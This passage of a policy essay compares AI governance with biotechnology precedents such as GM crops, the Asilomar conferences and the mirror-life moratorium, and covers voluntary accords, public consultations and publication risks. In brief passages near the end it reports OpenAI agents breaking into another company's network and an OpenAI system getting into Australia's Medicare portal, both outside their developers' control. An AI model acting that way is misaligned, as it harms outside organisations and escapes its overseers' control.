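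Embedded evaluators could make a company considerably more open about its conduct. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed the Hugging Face attack earlier, or objected to the delay over Medicare. Their value will depend on who appoints them and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The company would still set its own plans, and the evaluators would still be specialists watching how it carries them out.

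The White House accord of 29 September involved even fewer people. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Mathur (2026), in *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*, describes it as a voluntary, single-page document that asks companies for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Critics said the companies would be assessing themselves. Amodei signed it, then wrote some weeks later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

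Amodei published a second essay around the start of December, as did OpenAI's leaders. He now wanted testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block the training or release of a model. Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks. Mathur advised readers to be sceptical of such claims, having heard similar ones all year. Still, a law like the one Amodei wanted would let elected officials overrule a company, which the accord does not.

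The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones. Open models therefore get less government review, even though developers cannot withdraw them once they are released.

A few more people have spoken at public hearings. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). On 5 October New York City's council heard from AI companies and from people who had recently left them, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Former employees can tell the public things that a company would not. But a city council can do little about a model that runs in data centres elsewhere, unlike the Cambridge council in 1976, which could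 stop experiments within its city.

Developers have occasionally consulted the public, and at least two of these exercises led to changes. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions and could add their own. Anthropic found that the resulting rules overlapped by about half with those it had written itself. An experimental model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's rules and was about as capable. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models.

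OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. Respondents mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

These effects were real, and Anthropic's came from an exercise in which people could propose rules as well as approve them. But in both exercises, the company had already decided to build the product, and participants advised on how it should behave, for example when answering a question about politics or disability. Neither company asked them whether it should release a model that can break into well-protected computers, who should get to use such a model, or how soon they would want to be told if something went wrong.

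## How far the biological cases apply to AI

People who advise or criticise AI developers often cite GM crops as a warning, Asilomar as a model and mirror life as proof that scientists can stop a line of research. AI differs from all three in how much money is involved and how quickly competitors catch up, so some of these lessons apply better than others.

### GM crops as a precautionary tale

Andrew Grotto's paper *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* appeared on AI Pulse, a website for research on AI law and policy (UCLA Law, 2019). It describes GM organisms in words that could equally describe AI. In its account, the first products had reached the market after a long wait, and supporters expected them to lengthen lives, transform production and reduce poverty. The US government and mostly American companies had paid for the research. Most scientists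 and senior policymakers thought the products were safe, though many people accepted that some uses raised hard ethical questions. A few commentators warned that careless or malicious use could cause a global catastrophe, a familiar plot in science fiction.

GM crops are a warning for AI because Europeans rejected them despite their scientific backing, wealthy sponsors and large promised benefits. AI developers also have wealthy sponsors and promise large benefits, so the warning applies to them to that extent.

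The point about scientific backing no longer applies to AI, because experts are worried too, which makes it harder to dismiss worried people as ignorant. Regulators and most scientists told Europeans that GM food was safe, whereas OpenAI has rated its own best model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic says one of its models could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Europeans in the 1990s also had a recent reason to distrust reassurances. According to *Regulating Genetic Engineering* in Issues in Science and Technology, British officials had likened mad cow disease to scrapie, a sheep disease then widely assumed to be harmless to people. A developer that warns about its own product may be easier to believe, although some critics of GPT-2 saw OpenAI's warning as advertising.

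AI has also not so far divided Europeans from Americans as GM food did. *How Wide is the Atlantic* (Charumbira, 2026), an overview from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, summarises a talk by the political scientist Andreas Jungherr, who compared opinion in Germany and the United States. Whether people expected benefits from AI predicted their support for it better than their nationality did. Both populations were similarly wary of weapons that choose and kill people without human control. The overview considers the gap between elites and everyone else more important than the one between countries. Jungherr cautioned that elites and the media can overstate public resistance, and Marris found something similar among promoters of synthetic biology.

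Public opinion could still turn against AI. In Greece, opposition to GM food rose by 30 points in three years. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after chatbots became popular, and found that people had become less willing to accept AI. Differences between men and women, and between people with more and less education, had also grown.

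Rules written during a dispute can outlast it. The European Commission first proposed rules on GM organisms in 1988, and Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law adopted this June the most radical change to them in three decades. AI rules that lasted as long would apply to systems their drafters had not imagined. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a date to review the rules.

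### Who gains when researchers publish

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worried that AI researchers were copying their publication habits from the wrong field. They noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software company about a flaw before publishing it. One of the graduates who recreated GPT-2 objected that delays for software flaws often last only about a month.

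In their model, Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have got the information anyway or who cannot use it. It most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a finding. Ten could discover it themselves, and 60 could not use it even if they read the paper. Publication therefore helps the other 30. If the paper comes with working code, perhaps 40 of the 60 can also use the result, so publication helps 70 people. A chatbot that explains a difficult paper could have the same effect as the code, so an old paper can become more dangerous without any new publication.

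Disclosure helps defenders if they learn something new and more people then work on a solution. But a solution must also exist and reach the people who need it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, which few owners would do quickly. Some knowledge is no use for defence. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker.

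The table applies these questions to three cases. The AI model in the last column is a hypothetical one whose weights anyone can download.

| | Flaw in a web browser | Method for making a virus more contagious | AI model that is good at hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite likely, because many people look for flaws | Only a few expert teams might | Probably within months, if other developers release similar models |
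| Could they use it? | Many could | Only with laboratory skills | Yes, with enough computing power |
| What do defenders gain? | They learn what to repair | They learn that the danger is real | They get a tool for finding flaws |
| Is there a solution? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps a vaccine, after years | Yes, but they must repair each flaw separately |
| Does it reach people? | Mostly by automatic update | Slowly | Quickly for browsers, slowly for old systems |
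| Who gains more? | Defenders, after a short delay | Attackers | Whoever uses the model faster |

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it can stand in for a person in everyday social life. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which a software update cannot fix.

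Software that detects AI output is of limited help. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect it. When they removed the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. A public detector would let a forger do the same filtering. Checking telephone calls for fake voices might also mean monitoring everyone's calls and flagging some genuine ones.

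Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They had fake text and voices in mind. The most capable models of 2026 can also break into computers, and software is easier to repair than social habits, so for hacking the comparison with computer security is closer than it was in 2020. The main difference is that releasing a capable model gives everyone the means to look for many flaws, while a security researcher discloses one.

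The same model may also be able to help with a pathogen, where the table suggests withholding the details. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can allow one kind of help and block the other, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. A developer that releases the weights has to make one decision for both, and may have to base it on the model's most dangerous ability.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons this way, they all publish. This is good advice where a field can agree on a rule. It is less useful to an AI company whose foreign competitor will release a similar model in two months whatever the company does, because holding back would give up the benefits of publishing and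 delay the danger only briefly.

The model also leaves out accidents and most of the benefits of openness, including outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. A company can therefore use it to support withholding an AI system's weights, but not to justify hiding an incident.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In 2017 Bostrom could still write that "leading AI developers operate with a high degree of openness", as Chatham House recalls. He accepted that this openness was mostly good in the short term, but he worried about what would happen when companies came close to building advanced AI. Publishing source code and other technical work would help companies that were behind catch up, and a closer race makes it more likely that a company can win only by skipping any safety method that "incurs a delay or limits performance".

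Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and wants to spend four months on safety tests. It can do the tests and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to three months, the same tests would put it a month behind. Even a cautious company may then shorten the tests, especially if it thinks its rival would be less careful.

Leads in 2026 are short enough for a delay of a few weeks to matter. Anthropic's announced delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training would use up about two-thirds of the 64 days by which Claude Fable 5.1 led the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. That lead was short even though Anthropic had published neither Fable's weights nor a full account of how it made the model, so secrecy does not guarantee a long lead.

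Biologists also race one another, but usually for credit, so a virologist who spends an extra month on safety does not lose market share. Bostrom's argument therefore adds a reason to withhold technical detail, one that hardly came up in the bird flu and horsepox disputes.

How much weight to give faster progress depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes between benefiting people alive now and increasing the total well-being of all generations, with future people counting equally. Someone who is ill today may gain from faster progress, even if it adds a little risk. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live has more reason to accept a delay that makes a catastrophe less likely.

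Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on either view. Krakovna (2016) built on this in *Clopen AI* by distinguishing technical information, such as code and data, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She suggested that a company might publish the code that defines a system's aims while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. This would let outsiders judge the aims, which matter most to the public. They would learn less from such code about today's chatbots, whose behaviour depends heavily on training, so they would also have to test the finished model.

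Withholding research can also speed up a race. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals began to hold papers back. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fewer papers were appearing. They took this as confirmation that fission could produce a weapon and pressed Moscow harder to take the matter seriously.

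RAND's researchers made a similar argument for being open with China about mirror life, and it applies fairly well to AI. A government that sees a rival's companies stop publishing may assume the worst, and a clear statement of what the companies are building and how they test it could reduce that fear. But the government has to be able to check the statement, and software is much harder to check than a large nuclear plant.

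### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar. Participants drew up 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. In March 2023 the institute cited the principles in an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

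Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the worst part of the 1975 conference. A small group again chose the guests and wrote the text, and everyone else could only react to it. Several well-known critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan think this affected the content. For example, one principle is that AI should benefit as many people as possible, but there is no explanation of how this would happen in an unequal world.

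They also object to the organisers' interests. They associate the institute with longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority, and say this drew attention away from surveillance, discrimination and the power of large companies. Many of the people involved had a financial stake in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference. Berg warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late" for his approach.

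The institute's stated reason for such events is that meetings of experts from industry and academia around the world can improve "common understanding". It put the schedule and all the talks online. Max Tegmark, its president, said the 2023 letter was meant partly to make it possible to discuss the risks publicly.

The organisers' best reply is probably that they were starting a debate and had no power to settle it. The 1975 recommendations became federal rules, but nobody had to follow the 2017 principles. The agenda was also broader than in 1975 and included law, ethics and how people would live if machines took their jobs.

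The criticism that the conference dwelt on speculative dangers has also weakened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network. This was far less serious than human extinction, but it was a real case of AI systems acting outside their developers' control.

None of this answers the complaint about participation. People who watch a talk afterwards or sign a finished text have no say in what it covers, as synthetic biology's critics pointed out in 2006. The institute could have invited Gebru and Bender, or asked a residents' panel to draft its own principles.

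The Asilomar model mostly fails Berg's own test as a way of governing AI, because companies already dominate the field. But specialists can still use part of the model, meeting quickly to agree on how to contain a particular technical danger, provided that someone else can overrule them.

The citizens' review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, may be a better precedent. Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities also worked out local rules for gene splicing, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Public scrutiny did not drive the industry away from Cambridge, which came to have so many biotechnology companies that people called it "Genetown".

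A city cannot inspect an AI model trained in another state, but it can decide what its own police, schools and hospitals buy. American police forces have bought facial recognition software that no regulator had checked, and it has led to wrongful arrests of Black men. The Cambridge precedent therefore applies much better to how public bodies use AI than to how companies develop it.

Rules about how a technology is used can still leave large gaps. American courts mostly refused lie detector tests as evidence, but a 1983 government report estimated that organisations outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year for hiring. The early rules on gene splicing also left a gap, because they did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

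### Why mirror life researchers could stop

A lawyer writing in the Indian newspaper Mint in May 2026 asked why scientists had managed to halt work on mirror life when the 2023 letter failed to slow AI. He identified five conditions behind the restraint and argued that AI met none of them. Developments since then have changed that for some of the conditions.

| Condition | Mirror life | AI in late 2026 |
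|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that the harm would be uncontainable | Largely, though some biologists doubt the danger | Fails: developers think they can keep the risk low |
| No commercial money has gone into the dangerous ability | Holds: companies want mirror molecules rather than mirror cells | Fails: companies sell their most capable models |
| The community is small enough to coordinate | Holds | Holds in part: few companies lead, but others soon follow |
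| No state is competing to get there first | Holds, as far as anyone knows | Fails: the United States and China both want to lead |
| The pioneers are willing to stop | Holds | Holds in part: some have slowed down, but none has given up the goal |

People disagree about the harm from AI partly because it could take many forms. A mirror bacterium would be dangerous mainly because it could spread, and laboratories could easily avoid making one. A capable AI model might help a criminal, cure a disease or ignore its instructions, and the same company may expect all three. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model as "low" rather than "very low", which does not mean that such a model would be impossible to contain.

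Money tempts AI companies to continue sensitive research and also makes it hard in practice to stop. A university scientist who stops working on mirror life can apply for another grant, but an AI company that stops its research still has employees to pay and investors who expect a return, and its customers can move to a competitor the same day.

The size of the community depends on who has to agree. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September are a small group, but all are American, and Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. If the leading companies paused and their competitors did not, the pause would last only until the competitors caught up.

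Competition between states may be the hardest condition to change. A government loses little by promising never to build a mirror organism. But it could reasonably believe that a powerful AI system would help it find flaws in its own networks before a rival attacked them. In that case, being the only country to stop developing such systems would make it less safe, even if a halt by all countries would make everyone safer.

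Mint's columnist wrote that the people who mattered in 2023 were the founders of AI companies, who had no intention of slowing down. This is less true now, since Amodei and Altman have both called for a slower pace and their companies have briefly held back some training. But a delay of several weeks is very different from Adamala's decision to give up the aim of a project she had helped to lead.

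Mint suggests that mirror life researchers might have continued if any one of the five conditions had been missing. One case cannot establish this, and the 1974 pause in gene splicing counts against it, because scientists kept to that pause without agreeing on the danger. But the pause lasted less than a year, and most of the scientists expected to resume their work. A short pause probably needs fewer conditions than a permanent ban, so a temporary halt in AI might still be possible even though the comparison with mirror life fails.

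Another difference is that giving up mirror bacteria sacrifices little, whereas a broad pause in AI would slow other research. The column points out that AI speeds up work in biology and immunology, the fields that revealed the danger of mirror life.

Mint allows that the comparison might work for narrow areas, such as AI that designs organisms by itself. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3 already left data on certain viruses out of training, and few companies would lose much money if their models could not make a human virus more contagious. But vaccine researchers want some of the same abilities, and a general chatbot may acquire them without anyone intending it. The lesson of mirror life applies to research that specialists carry out for one dangerous purpose, but less well to abilities that arise as a side effect of building a popular product.

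### Who knows, who benefits and who can refuse

Europeans who ate the first GM soy usually did not know it, gained nothing obvious from it and could not easily avoid it. Most people who open a chatbot know they are using AI, see some benefit in it and can choose not to use it. People who are subject to an AI system that someone else has chosen are in a position closer to that of the Europeans who ate GM soy.

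| | Unlabelled GM soy in 1996 | A chatbot | AI that screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know? | Usually not | Usually | Often not |
| Who benefits most directly? | Farmers and the seed company | The user and the developer | The employer |
| Can the person refuse? | Only by avoiding many processed foods | Usually, unless work or school requires it | Rarely, without giving up the job |

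This helps explain why people can be enthusiastic about one use of AI and hostile to another. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* found that people accepted AI more readily for medical diagnosis than for hiring, although the EU's AI law classes both as high-risk. A patient stands to gain from a better diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. People likewise preferred GM medicines to GM food.

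The popularity of chatbots is poor evidence that people will accept AI everywhere. According to a Sentience Institute study of GM food, one term for the technology became dominant early. "AI" similarly covers chatbots, facial recognition and software that designs proteins, so a scandal over one could damage the others.

Kuzma (2018), in *Regulating Gene Edited Crops*, reports that 46 per cent of American consumers said they actively avoided GM food, and that sales of food labelled as non-GM rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016. In one study, consumers were willing to pay 20 per cent more to avoid GM ingredients. These shoppers could avoid GM food because companies sold labelled alternatives.

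Labels would help less with AI than with GM food, because disclosure is useful only where people also have a real alternative. A bank could tell customers that software will assess their loan applications, but someone who needs the loan can do little with that information unless the bank also offers human review. Facial recognition is even harder to avoid. Companies have collected photographs from websites without asking the people in them, and American police can search images of half the country's adults.

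European supermarkets rejected GM food on their shoppers' behalf. No group of buyers has the same reason to reject AI, because businesses that buy it usually expect to save money. Large customers could still make demands that an individual cannot. A national health service, for example, could refuse to buy from a developer that did not promise to report security incidents within three days.

Some campaigners hope to repeat the European victory. In Bioneers' *The Illusion of Control*, a veteran of the GM dispute says campaigners succeeded by encouraging healthy doubt and offering organic food as an alternative. *Go Mobilize*, by a participant in several AI protests, examines whether similar protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI.

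European campaigners drove GM food off the shelves but did not stop Americans from growing it. Its removal was enough for many shoppers, who mainly wanted to avoid eating it. But a country that refused to use AI would still be exposed to attacks carried out with models from abroad. One of OpenAI's systems got into Australia's Medicare portal, regardless of whether Australians used the company's products.
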